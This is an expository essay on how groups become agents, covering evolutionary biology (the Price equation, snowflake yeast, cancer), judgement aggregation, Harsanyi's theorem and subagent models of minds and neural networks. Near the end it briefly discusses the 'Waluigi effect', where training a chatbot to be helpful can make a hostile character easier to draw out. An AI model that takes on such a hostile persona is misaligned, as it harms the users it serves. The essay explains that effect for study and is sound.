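Biologists call a member that helps its group at a loss to itself a cooperator, and one that takes the benefit without helping a defector. Suppose every animal in a group of ten starts with two offspring. Each cooperator gives up two of its own and adds one to every member's total, including its own. The table shows one generation in two such groups.

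| | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 8, with 8 offspring each | 2, with 10 each | 80% | 64 of 84, or 76% |
| Group two | 2, with 2 offspring each | 8, with 4 each | 20% | 4 of 36, or 11% |
| Both groups | 10 | 10 | 50% | 68 of 120, or 57% |

If one cooperator in group one became a defector, it would have 9 offspring instead of 8, but the group would have 76 instead of 84. The share of cooperators falls within both groups. Their share of the whole population still rises, because the group with more cooperators has more than twice as many offspring as the other.

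An equation by George Price separates the two effects:

change in cooperators' share = cov(W, P) + average of cov(w, p)

Covariance (cov) is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. P is the cooperators' share of a group, and W is the group's average number of offspring divided by the population average of 6. Lowercase letters stand for the same quantities in individual members, so p is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. W is 1.4 for group one and 0.6 for group two, which makes the first term +12.0 percentage points. The second term is −5.3 points, so cooperators gain 6.7 points in total. Biologists call the first term between-group selection and the second within-group selection.

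The gain depends on the groups having different mixes. If the next generation's groups all had the same mix, the first term would be zero and the cooperators' share would fall to just under half.

The first term can be positive even when the members of a group don't affect each other. For example, if sharp-eyed animals have more offspring, a group that happens to contain many of them will do well. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, describes an alternative, contextual analysis, which counts as group selection only the effect of a group's character on the fitness of individuals. By that method, there is no group selection in the sharp-eyed example.

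### When selection makes a group an agent

Several times in the history of life, things that had lived separately became parts of a new individual. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (2024) lists genes joining to form genomes, genomes to form complex cells, cells to form bodies, and organisms to form societies. Biologists call these events transitions in individuality.

*Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) proposed an exact test for when such a transition has happened. It treats a group as an agent that uses its traits to have as many offspring as possible, and checks whether this assumption gives the right answers about gene frequencies. The test consists of six links between the description of the group as an agent and the description of gene frequencies. For example, if every group is already doing as well as it can, selection should change no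 gene frequencies. Conversely, if selection is changing no gene frequencies and no new gene could spread, every group should be doing as well as it can.

All six links hold if the members of each group are genetically identical. Four hold if members differ genetically but all members of a group have the same expected number of offspring, so that none can gain at another's expense. Gardner and Grafen found that none of the links holds in general if members differ and can compete. The two groups in the table therefore fail the test, even though selection between them is more than twice as strong as selection within them. Someone who looked only at the groups' success would expect cooperators to gain 12 points, almost double the true figure.

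The two links that fail without genetic identity concern improvements that help only if several members have them at once. Suppose a nest would be safer if at least two of its members gave an alarm call. A new gene for calling is useless while it is rare, because its carrier is the only caller in the nest, so the population's nests can stay silent. In a clonal group, every member has the gene as soon as the founder does.

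No real species meets this standard perfectly. Gardner and Grafen reply that the usual theory of individual organisms is an idealisation too, since it assumes that genes never bias their own transmission into eggs and sperm, and some do. They would apply the idea of a group agent wherever within-group selection is negligible. Others have re-examined the links themselves, and *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* distinguishes two ways of understanding them that have different implications. The 2009 model also counts all individuals at a stage when they have no separate roles, which is awkward for insects with queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025) extend the theory to such colonies in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*.

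### Removing the competition

An animal that starts life as a fertilised egg consists of copies of one cell, apart from new mutations. Such uniformity helps cooperators. If the same twenty animals were sorted into one group of ten cooperators and one of ten defectors, each cooperator would have 10 offspring and each defector 2. The cooperators' share would rise from 50 to 83 per cent in one generation, and no animal would have fewer offspring than others in its group.

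Policing works even if the members differ. Suppose policing in the original two groups divided the offspring equally, so that each member of group one had 8.4 and each member of group two had 3.6. Cooperators would then rise to 62 per cent, which is exactly the gain due to between-group selection. Honeybee workers police each other by eating eggs that other workers lay.

A worker doesn't need any concern for the colony to do this. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen has mated with n males, the worker's relatedness to another worker's son is on average

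1/8 + 1/(4n)

Francis Ratnieks argued in 1988 that whether a worker should remove other workers' eggs depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If the queen has ten mates, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.15, compared with 0.25 to the queen's son, so she passes on more of her genes by removing the workers' eggs and leaving the queen's. With a single mate, her relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375, and she would do better to spare the workers' eggs. Gardner and Grafen conclude that this policing helps to make a colony an agent, but that it evolved for the benefit of individual workers rather than the colony.

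Many animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs or sperm, called the germ line, early in development. A later mutation in a muscle cell may help that cell multiply, but it cannot reach the next generation. In *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae, and identified early separation of the germ line as key to the evolution of complex bodies. A comparison of living species cannot easily show whether early separation helped by reducing conflict or in some other way.

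Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was to suppress. Some have argued that conflict resolution played only a minor role when relatives joined to form a larger whole, as in the origin of multicellular bodies, and Bourke accepts this in a narrow sense. If the first bodies consisted of identical cells, they may not have needed any means of suppressing conflict.

### Snowflake yeast

Yeast normally lives as single cells. If it loses the gene *ACE2*, daughter cells stay attached to their mothers and grow into branching clusters known as snowflake yeast. A cluster breaks when the cells inside it become too crowded, and each piece grows into a new cluster. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* (2015), every new cluster goes through a genetic bottleneck of one cell, so its members are usually genetically identical. The way the branches grow produces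 this uniformity without any defence against cheats.

In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) let such clusters grow for a day, kept those that sank fastest and repeated this 600 times, over about 3,000 generations. In the five populations that could not use oxygen, the average cluster radius grew from 16 to 434 micrometres, which increased the volume about 20,000 times, and the number of cells per cluster rose from about 100 to 450,000. The ten populations that used oxygen remained microscopic, probably because cells in a large cluster compete for scarce oxygen. In the populations that grew large, the cells became longer, which reduced crowding, and their branches tangled, so a cluster could hold together even after some bonds between its cells broke.

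In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the populations for 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. In all ten, cells with doubled genomes became dominant within 50 days and stayed dominant. Yeast usually loses such extra DNA within a few hundred generations, but here it made the cells, and therefore the clusters, larger. When the researchers grew descendants of these yeasts for 70 days in conditions that favoured small clusters, 22 of 40 populations lost some of the extra DNA. The cells had therefore kept the extra DNA because of its effect on the group.

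None of this shows what would have happened without genetic identity. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, compared 20 populations of snowflake yeast with 20 of "floc" yeast, whose separate cells clump with whatever cells are nearby. They selected both types for fast growth and fast sinking for 24 weeks, then had the evolved yeast compete with its ancestors.

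| | Snowflake yeast | Floc yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in sinking speed when grown alone | 1.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Advantage over ancestors while growing | 5.5% | 24% |
| Advantage over ancestors while sinking | 28% | 3%, not clearly above zero |

Floc yeast improved its sinking far more than snowflake yeast did, but gained almost nothing from it in competition. Its clumps picked up ancestral cells and carried them to the bottom, so competitors benefited too, whereas snowflake clusters carried only their own kind. Floc yeast still ended up with the larger total advantage, 15 per cent against 7, so clonal groups didn't adapt faster overall. But most of the snowflake yeast's gain came from better groups, while floc yeast gained mainly from faster-growing cells.

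Groups can also persist without eliminating free-riders. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a similar experiment with a dairy yeast. Clusters evolved in all ten populations within about 70 generations, but single-celled free-riders survived.

In all these experiments the researchers chose which groups survived. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that selection for sinking does not copy any particular pressure in nature. The clusters also show that a group can satisfy Gardner and Grafen's test without being goal-directed in the sense of persistence and plasticity. A snowflake cluster grows until the strain breaks it and has no known way to correct its size towards a target.

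### Cancer as selection among cells

A body's cells start out genetically identical because they all come from one fertilised egg, but they then mutate, and some mutations help a cell to divide more often or avoid dying. In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell proposed that tumours grow and change by natural selection among such cells. Even a mutation that gives a cell only 10 per cent more descendants per generation than its neighbours would spread from one cell in a million to half of the tissue in about 145 generations.

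This account explains why most tumours descend from a single cell, and why a drug that kills nearly all of a tumour often leaves resistant cells that grow back. It also explains why large animals, which have more cells that could mutate, need strong defences. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that can make damaged cells stop dividing or destroy themselves, while humans have one.

But a mutant cell line can outcompete neighbouring cells and spread without causing cancer. Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues (2018) found that by middle age, cells with mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* often cover much of the healthy human oesophagus. These mutations are less common in oesophageal cancers than in the normal tissue.

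### Cancer as a return to older behaviour

The physicist Paul Davies and the astronomer Charles Lineweaver asked in 2011 why tumours in different people and organs behave so similarly. They suggested that cancer reactivates a set of genes from the time when animals were loose colonies of cells with little division of labour. On this view, cells inherited the ability to grow uncontrollably and invade tissue, and newer genes normally keep it switched off, so mutations don't have to create it. Others extend the idea further back, to single-celled ancestors.

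Anna Trigos and colleagues (2017) found some support for this idea in seven types of solid tumour. Genes that date from single-celled life were generally more active than in normal tissue, and genes that arose with multicellular animals were less active. However, the machinery for cell division also dates from single-celled life, so any fast-growing tissue would probably show part of this pattern. A better test would compare tumours with healthy tissue growing equally fast, such as a healing wound.

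Davies and Lineweaver's hypothesis is compatible with selection among cells. Selection could favour whichever mutations switch the old abilities back on.

### Cancer as lost connection

Levin suggests that a cancer cell's goals shrink to the scale of one cell because it has lost contact with the electrical signals through which cells may share a target shape. On this view, the cell then treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit.

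Brook Chernet and Levin tested part of this in tadpoles in 2013. They injected frog embryos with cancer-causing genes, which led to tumour-like growths. The cells at these sites had an abnormal voltage before any growth was visible. When the researchers added ion channels that restored the normal voltage, fewer tadpoles developed growths, even though the genes were still present. In 2011, Douglas Blackiston, Levin and colleagues had changed the voltage of certain cells in tadpoles without introducing any cancer-causing gene. Pigment cells elsewhere in the body then multiplied and invaded other tissues, much as they do in melanoma.

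These experiments show that a cell's surroundings can restrain a harmful mutation or produce cancer-like behaviour without one. They are weaker evidence that disconnection is the cause. Chernet and Levin traced the effect of voltage to a protein that carries butyrate into the cell. Butyrate is a small molecule that can change gene activity, so voltage might act inside each cell separately. In 2015, Chernet, Chris Fields and Levin disrupted gap junctions in tadpoles with a cancer-causing gene. If isolation caused the tumours, this should have produced more, but it produced fewer. The result still suggests that distant cells influence tumours through gap junctions, though the influence isn't always protective.

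### Can too much control break up a group?

Bennett takes up the idea that cancer is a loss of collective identity (in Stack Theory, a policy correct for every part) and uses it to describe failures in systems of any kind. Suppose that harsh conditions or control from above rule out some of their policies, and let Π̂ⱼ be the set still available to part j. Bennett calls a collective of m parts over-constrained if

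Π̂₁ ∩ Π̂₂ ∩ … ∩ Π̂ₘ = ∅

He proves that any policy such a system follows is available to only some of its parts, because a policy available to all of them would belong to the intersection, which is empty. He uses "splinter" to mean a set of parts that still share a policy.

The cart's two motors share only policy b, which keeps the cart in the middle. If a controller forbids b and makes each motor commit to an exact position, the left motor can use only ab and the right motor only bc. The cart can follow either policy, but each policy suits only one motor.

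Bennett infers that tight control makes a collective more likely to break up, especially in difficult conditions, and that designers should constrain parts no more than the purpose requires. He calls such a break-up "cancer-like", but the analogy is loose because his model has no reproduction, so a splinter cannot grow at the expense of the rest. By his definition, a body also acts through a splinter when it carries on after a damaged cell destroys itself, even though the cell's death protects the body from cancer.

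The intersection can also become empty because a part has gained freedom. Suppose the right motor no longer has to stay in the middle, and every position in the right half of the track is now correct for it. Its correct policies must then leave all those positions open, and only the empty policy and c do. The left motor's correct policies are still b and ab, so the two motors no longer share one, even though neither is more tightly controlled than before. The proposition therefore establishes what follows when parts have no common policy, but it doesn't support Bennett's view that excessive control is the usual reason they have none.

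### Too much control or too little?

Bennett's explanation and the evolutionary one seem to lead to opposite advice on keeping a group together. Bennett would loosen control, while an evolutionary biologist would suppress competition more firmly.

For cancer, most of the evidence favours the evolutionary explanation. People who inherit a faulty copy of *TP53* have a very high risk of cancer. Organ transplant recipients take drugs that weaken the immune system. Eric Engels and colleagues (2011) studied about 175,000 transplants in the United States and found that recipients were about twice as likely as other people to develop cancer. Part of this increase comes from viruses that a healthy immune system would control, rather than from weaker policing of the body's own cells.

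The two explanations also differ in how cooperation should break down. If excessive control is the cause, many parts should stop cooperating at about the same time, even if they are genetically identical, and most should resume when the control eases. If selection is the cause, the breakdown should start in one line of cells and spread over generations, and easing control should not reverse it. The single-cell origin of most tumours fits selection. The tadpole experiments complicate this, because restoring a normal voltage suppressed growths without removing their genetic cause. But the treatment restored a signal that normally restrains cells, so the result doesn't show that the cells had been under too much control.

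An experiment could put both clonal and mixed groups under tight and loose control. If clonal groups broke up under tight control, before new mutants had time to spread, that would support Bennett. If mixed groups broke up under loose control, that would support the evolutionary explanation, and the experiment could find both results.

The two recommendations are compatible if one applies to cheating and the other to how the parts do their work. Honeybee workers prevent each other from reproducing, but no bee has to tell a forager which flower to visit. A newt's body limits how often its kidney cells divide, but the cells can form a tubule in more than one way. In Stack Theory, a ban on cheating and an order about how to do the work are both restrictions on policy. Deciding which restrictions to relax therefore also requires knowing which ones stop the parts from gaining at each other's expense.

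## Can a group's goals be derived from its members' goals?

Rules against cheating can hold a group together, but they don't determine what the group should believe or aim for. The obvious approach is to combine what its members believe and want. Economists and philosophers have studied many methods for doing this, and some methods can produce contradictory beliefs or goals for the group even when every member is honest and consistent.

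### The discursive dilemma

Three judges have to decide whether a man is liable for breaking a contract. By law he is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and he breached it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the judges reach an inconsistent set of answers by majority vote: the contract was valid, the man breached it, and he is not liable.

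The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found that a majority of judges can accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects its conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this problem can arise in any group that has to answer connected questions. In one example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree if the danger were serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable, but each rejects a different one of these premises. Two of the three therefore accept each premise, but nobody supports the purchase. If the group reasons from the premises that the majority accepts, it will decide to buy the guard even though all its members oppose doing so.

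The questions need not come up at the same time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to vote in September on cuts to other spending, its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently choose. Any group that pursues a purpose over time will keep facing this problem.

### Why no similar voting rule escapes

List and Pettit prove that the fault extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that turn any consistent individual judgements into group judgements, treat all members alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each proposition depends only on who accepts it. No such procedure always gives the group a set of judgements that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

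For three members, the judges' votes are enough to prove this. If the procedure treats all members equally and all propositions equally, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members support it. The propositions "p", "q" and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three means rejecting "not both p and q", so the group must accept "p and q", which implies p, a proposition it has also rejected. A similar split produces a contradiction in any larger group.

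According to Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, this was the first of a long list of such impossibility theorems. Groups avoid the contradiction in practice by giving up one of the conditions:

- They can discuss the matter until their views line up from left to right, as on a political spectrum. Majority voting then always gives the view of the member in the middle, who is consistent.
- They can let one person decide.
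- They can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows.
- They can demand a larger majority. With k questions, the group never contradicts itself if it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, because at least one consistent member then agrees with everything it accepts. With three judges and three questions this means unanimity, and the court in the example would decide nothing.

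### Does the group have a mind of its own?

A court that votes on each premise separately finds the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges think he is not. List and Pettit conclude that a group that insists on consistency may have to overrule a majority of its members on some question. The judges' views on liability alone therefore don't determine the court's view.

According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), List and Pettit later took the position that groups literally have attitudes, and that we cannot analyse these in terms of the members' attitudes. They also hold that good explanations of what groups do should not appeal to any force beyond individuals' attitudes and behaviour.

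A sceptic can reply that "the court believes he is liable" is shorthand. Anyone who knows the judges' votes on both premises and the rule for combining them can derive the court's verdict, and that rule is one that people adopted and follow. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also denies that these theorems show that some group agents cannot be reduced to individuals. The theorem itself seems neutral on whether such a reduction is possible. It rules out deriving the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone, but the group's view could still follow from everything the members think, together with their procedure.

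Strategic voting is a practical problem for group minds. The second judge believes the man is not liable. If she also votes "no" on the contract, against her real opinion, only one judge accepts it and the court finds him not liable. The court's judgements are still consistent, but its official view of the contract no longer matches what most of its members think.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Judgements are either yes or no, but people want some things more than others, and a utility function can represent how much they want each one. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities.

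The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what happens when both the members and the group are agents of this kind. Suppose that they agree on all the probabilities, and that the group respects unanimity, so that it is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

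To see why, consider two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility. The group must be indifferent between them, so its expected utility can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two, and so is the group's. With a biased coin, each is an average weighted by the coin's probabilities. The group's expected utility must therefore be a linear function of the members' expected utilities, which means a weighted sum.

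The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, no weight can be negative, but a group that follows one member and ignores the rest still meets the conditions.

### Ngo's complaint

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a group is too rigid if its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the number of cakes they get. With ten cakes and weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the group's utility is 6 if Alice gets everything, 5 if they share equally and 4 if Bob gets everything, so the group gives all the cakes to Alice. With weights of 0.5 each, every division scores 5, so the group has no reason to prefer sharing equally.

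Part of this rigidity comes from the example, because most people care less about their tenth cake than their first. If each person's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, equal weights give five cakes each, and weights of two to one give Alice eight and Bob two.

The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. If Alice and Bob have one cake that can't be cut, they might prefer to toss a coin for it. An agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer the toss to both of its possible results, since the toss's expected utility lies between theirs. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. One can reply that the loser of a fair toss has a different outcome from someone who never had a chance, and give the two outcomes different utilities. But then "Bob gets the cake" no longer describes an outcome completely, and the members' utilities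 have to depend on how the group decides as well as what it decides.

Ngo also worries that members may lie about their utilities, which a group usually learns by asking them. In the square-root example with equal weights, Alice can get eight cakes instead of five by claiming to like cake twice as much as she does. Once Bob sees he will get less than he expected, he has a reason to leave.

### Coalitional agency

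Ngo proposes that members should agree on a decision procedure rather than a single utility function. A good procedure would be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. In his simplest example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. If both care only about size, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly. But a cutter who knows that the chooser loves icing can still manipulate the procedure by cutting a smaller piece that has most of the icing and keeping the larger one.

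He calls the larger idea coalitional agency. An agent consists of subagents, roughly consistent clusters of beliefs and goals, which cooperate and compete, and each of these may consist of smaller ones. They would use three mechanisms:

- A prediction market would set the whole agent's beliefs. A subagent that thinks an event is more likely than its market price suggests can buy shares in it, and profits if it is right.
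- An auction would choose actions. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives the reward, so none of them gains by bidding more than it expects the plan to earn. Ngo prefers an auction to a market here because a complicated plan needs one subagent in control of all its steps.
- A vote would settle which goals to judge plans by, because no later event can show that one goal was the right one. Ngo suggests drawing one ballot at random, so that each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Two subagents with different favourites then have a reason to switch both their votes to a compromise.

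Earlier work by Andrew Critch gives some support for the market. He showed that if two parties with different beliefs build a machine to serve them both, an efficient machine gives increasing priority to the party whose predictions come true, so each party is in effect betting its influence on its beliefs.

Ngo hopes that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination, but he has not proved that they would and calls the proposal tentative. If they did, we could treat the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the vote's result as its goals. Random ballots have known drawbacks. They reward subagents for starting from extreme positions, because others will then offer them more to compromise. They may also make the whole hard to recognise as an agent, since the simulated countries that let a random citizen decide did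 badly on the causal test for collective agents.

### Committees that need everyone's consent

A group can make decisions by changing nothing unless every member agrees. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a committee that orders pizza this way. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The committee won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

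This committee isn't indifferent between the two. A small bonus would make an indifferent agent switch, but the pepperoni lover would refuse a mushroom pizza even with extra mushrooms. The committee's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent, so no utility function can represent them.

Philosophers often test preferences with a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes this as a situation in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. A committee that needs everyone's consent is safe from this because no swap it accepts, and therefore no series of swaps, can leave any member worse off. Wentworth also argues the converse, that if an agent has finitely many options and its preferences never run in a circle, some committee of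 this kind has exactly the same preferences.

Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, takes the opposite view, that incomplete preferences by themselves make an agent vulnerable to money pumps. The disagreement depends on what the agent does when it has no preference between two options. If it sometimes swaps A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A, it ends up worse off than it started. Wentworth's committee keeps A, so it avoids this loss.

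### Missing a sure gain

Avoiding sure losses is a weak requirement, since an agent that refuses every offer meets it too. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* contrasts it with a stronger one, that an agent should also take every certain gain. Committees can fail this. Wentworth came to agree and said so in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which uses two members, David and John, with these utilities:

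| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza. Someone offers to swap it for an anchovy pizza, and will later offer to swap the anchovy pizza for pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. But David will veto the second swap, so John vetoes the first and they keep the mushroom pizza.

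They can fix this with a contract in which John accepts the first swap and David promises to accept the second. If the second offer is certain, both gain. If it comes with probability q, David's expected utility under the contract is 3 − q, which is always more than 1. John's is 1 + 2q, which is more than 2 only if q is above one half. Below that, no contract about these two swaps can help them both, even one that decides at random who gives way.

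*Why Not Subagents?* argues more generally that members with gaps of this kind can always find a contract, possibly a randomised one, that moves some probability from a worse option to one that everybody prefers. Such contracts fill in the committee's missing preferences, and once no further gains are possible, the committee has a utility function. The pizza example shows that this depends on which offers are likely. In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth answers other counterexamples by saying that they rely on very few possible trades and would matter much less in a larger world. That seems plausible for financial markets, where traders can write contracts about almost anything, but less so for the parts of an animal.

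In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that an agent needs complete preferences to avoid these failures. He proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy cannot lose because of gaps in its preferences, and never has to act against the preferences it does have. In the later discussion, he adds that an agent that looks ahead could accept anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni.

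This works well for a single agent with no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, because it loses nothing by carrying out the plan. But David does have a preference, so he will want to abandon the plan as soon as the anchovy pizza arrives. A real committee therefore needs a way to hold its members to a plan, which the contract provides.

### Pooling beliefs

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, apply similar ideas to the inside of a neural network. They represent an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes and define an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability, so the agent prefers outcomes to which it gives higher probability. They chose this measure because developers train language models to give real text the highest possible log-probability.

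There are two common ways to combine several such agents into one. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, using the weights as powers, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P ∝ P₁^β₁ × P₂^β₂

This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with log-probabilities as the utilities. It suits neural networks because many of them add scores from different components and then convert the total into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying the components' probabilities.

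Suppose Anna and Ben both usually want to go to the cinema, but Anna occasionally prefers the opera and Ben occasionally prefers boxing. The example is symmetrical, so the last column applies to both of them.

| | Opera | Boxing | Cinema | Each person's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 9% | 1% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Ben alone | 1% | 9% | 90% | −0.358 |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.445 |
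| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% | −0.318 |

Logarithmic pooling leaves both members better off than alone, because it favours the outcome that neither dislikes. Lee and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever there are at least three outcomes. With linear pooling, which they compare to letting a randomly chosen member decide, nobody can gain without someone else losing. Ngo suggested a similar random ballot for coalitional agency, and his proposal can avoid this problem only if the subagents negotiate compromises before the draw.

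With two outcomes, even logarithmic pooling cannot benefit both agents. The pool's probability for the first outcome always lies between the two agents' probabilities. For both to gain, the agent with the lower probability would have to prefer the first outcome, and so give it a probability above one half, while the agent with the higher probability would have to prefer the second, and so give the first a probability below one half. This is impossible because the lower probability would then exceed the higher one.

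The possibility result depends on an unusual baseline. On her own, Anna goes to the opera 9 per cent of the time, although by this measure she prefers the cinema. If she always went to the cinema, her expected utility would be −0.105, higher than any pool that sometimes chose something else could give her. Joining Ben helps her only because she doesn't maximise her own utility when alone. This is a reasonable description of a language model that picks words at random according to their probabilities, but a poor one of most people or firms.

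Some of the other results are reasons not to read too much into a division into parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any such agent can be split into any number of different subagents. For example, a fair coin is an equal pool of one agent that gives heads 90 per cent and another that gives it 10 per cent, or of a pair at 60 and 40, and we cannot tell from the coin's behaviour which pair it contains, if either. They also show that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, so a bargain that suits a trade union may not suit every faction within it.

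Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a chatbot to be helpful can make it easier to draw out a hostile character. They prove that if a friendly component gains weight while overall behaviour stays almost the same, some opposing component must gain weight too. This follows largely from the assumption that behaviour barely changes, but developers who train a model to be helpful usually want its behaviour to change. They also say that their components need not correspond to any circuit or persona identifiable in a real model.

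### Kulveit's requirements

In 2024 Jan Kulveit described what he would want from a theory of hierarchical agency, meaning agents made of other agents. It should use the same type of mathematical object at every level, so if it describes employees as agents, it should describe their company as an agent too, not as a contract. It should be expressive enough for real cases, including ones where a company and its employees believe different things. It should also represent goals, including those one level has for another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

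| | Same type of object at each level? | How it represents goals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement aggregation | Yes, if the procedure keeps the group consistent | As yes-or-no judgements about what to do | How much members want things |
| Harsanyi's sum | Yes | As utilities | Different beliefs, fair procedures |
| Unanimity committee | Only if members can have incomplete preferences too | As rankings | Uncertainty, majorities, orders |
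| Logarithmic pooling | Yes | As probabilities | Bargaining, lying, leaving |
| Coalitional agency | Not yet shown | As the results of votes | An exact definition |

The committee model is easy to fix by allowing members to have incomplete preferences. A member can then be a committee itself, and a committee of committees accepts the same swaps as one large committee of all the smaller committees' members.

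None of these theories deals well with goals that one level has for another. In Harsanyi's theorem, a company can want loyal employees only to the extent that its members' own utilities favour loyalty. Logarithmic pooling represents outcomes and weights, but not attempts by the whole to change its parts. Kulveit also wants a theory that can describe a whole as kind to its parts, for instance when a person handles conflicting desires without suppressing any of them.

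### Are the parts really agents?

Wentworth guesses that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other. His theorem is weak evidence for this, since a committee can represent any incomplete preferences that don't run in a circle, whatever produces them. Someone who cannot choose between two jobs may have optimisers in her brain that favour different ones, but she may also lack information or not have finished thinking. His argument depends mostly on the unanimity rule, which would work just as well if the members were only lists of criteria, like a buyer's rule that a new car must be no slower and no less safe than the old one.

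Kulveit and Ngo both want a theory that applies at every scale, from parts of a mind to countries. Ngo calls such a theory scale-free, and distinguishes it from a theory where each layer does a different job. But Matni and colleagues found that layers in a control system are useful because they differ, with a slow planner above a fast controller. A theory that describes the planner and the controller in the same terms could fail to explain why the system has both.

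Game theory is a good precedent for the optimists because it applies to board games, auctions and arms races without fully describing any of them. It works when the players have separate interests and can act on them. Employees can lie to their manager or resign, and cells can mutate and multiply at the body's expense. The components of a neural network may have no separate interests, because a single training process adjusts them all to improve the same score. If so, incentive-compatible procedures would matter a great deal in a firm but hardly at all in a neural network.

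Ngo expects conflict even inside a single mind, because any goal that can learn from experience will learn to compete with the goals that block it. Researchers could look for this in a trained network by strengthening one component and checking whether a rival component then produces stronger signals on the same task.

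## Where are the goals in a computing stack, and can AI agents form a larger agent?

A trained neural network is the top layer of a computing stack. When someone asks a language model for the capital of France, the model turns the question into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A library, a collection of ready-made programs, turns each multiplication into calls to CUDA, a platform for programming graphics processors. CUDA divides the work among thousands of threads that run in parallel. Each thread runs a list of instructions such as "multiply these two numbers and add a third". The instruction set defines what each instruction does, and the processor's transistors carry it out.

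It is natural to describe the model as trying to answer the question, but nothing below the model is trying to. If someone scrambled the weights, the library and the processor would carry out the new computation just as accurately, and neither would correct the resulting nonsense to "Paris".

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly distinguishes a process, which executes a program, from an agent, which pursues a goal. A process is an operating system's unit of running software. The system can give a process memory, limit it or stop it, but cannot represent what the process is for. It therefore stops a process without considering the value of letting it finish.

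The lower layers do contain some small goals. A processor keeps its temperature below a limit by slowing its clock when it gets too hot. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, uses programs called operators. An operator might compare the number of running copies of a service with the number an engineer asked for, and start or stop copies until the two match. It reaches the target from any starting number and restores it after a crash, so it has both plasticity and persistence. The paper still distinguishes operators from newer agents because a developer fixed the operator's responses in advance, while an agent built on a language model can work out a course of action after someone gives it a goal.

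### Bennett's comparison with living things

Bennett accepts that the data in a computer's lower layers changes, but points out that the meaning of an instruction stays the same while the machine is in use. The engineers who designed x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers, built some human ways of calculating into silicon and then left them unchanged, which he calls "fire and forget". Only the upper layers adapt, mainly the model's weights and other software. In an animal, cells and tissues adapt too, so he concludes that living things are more intelligent than present AI.

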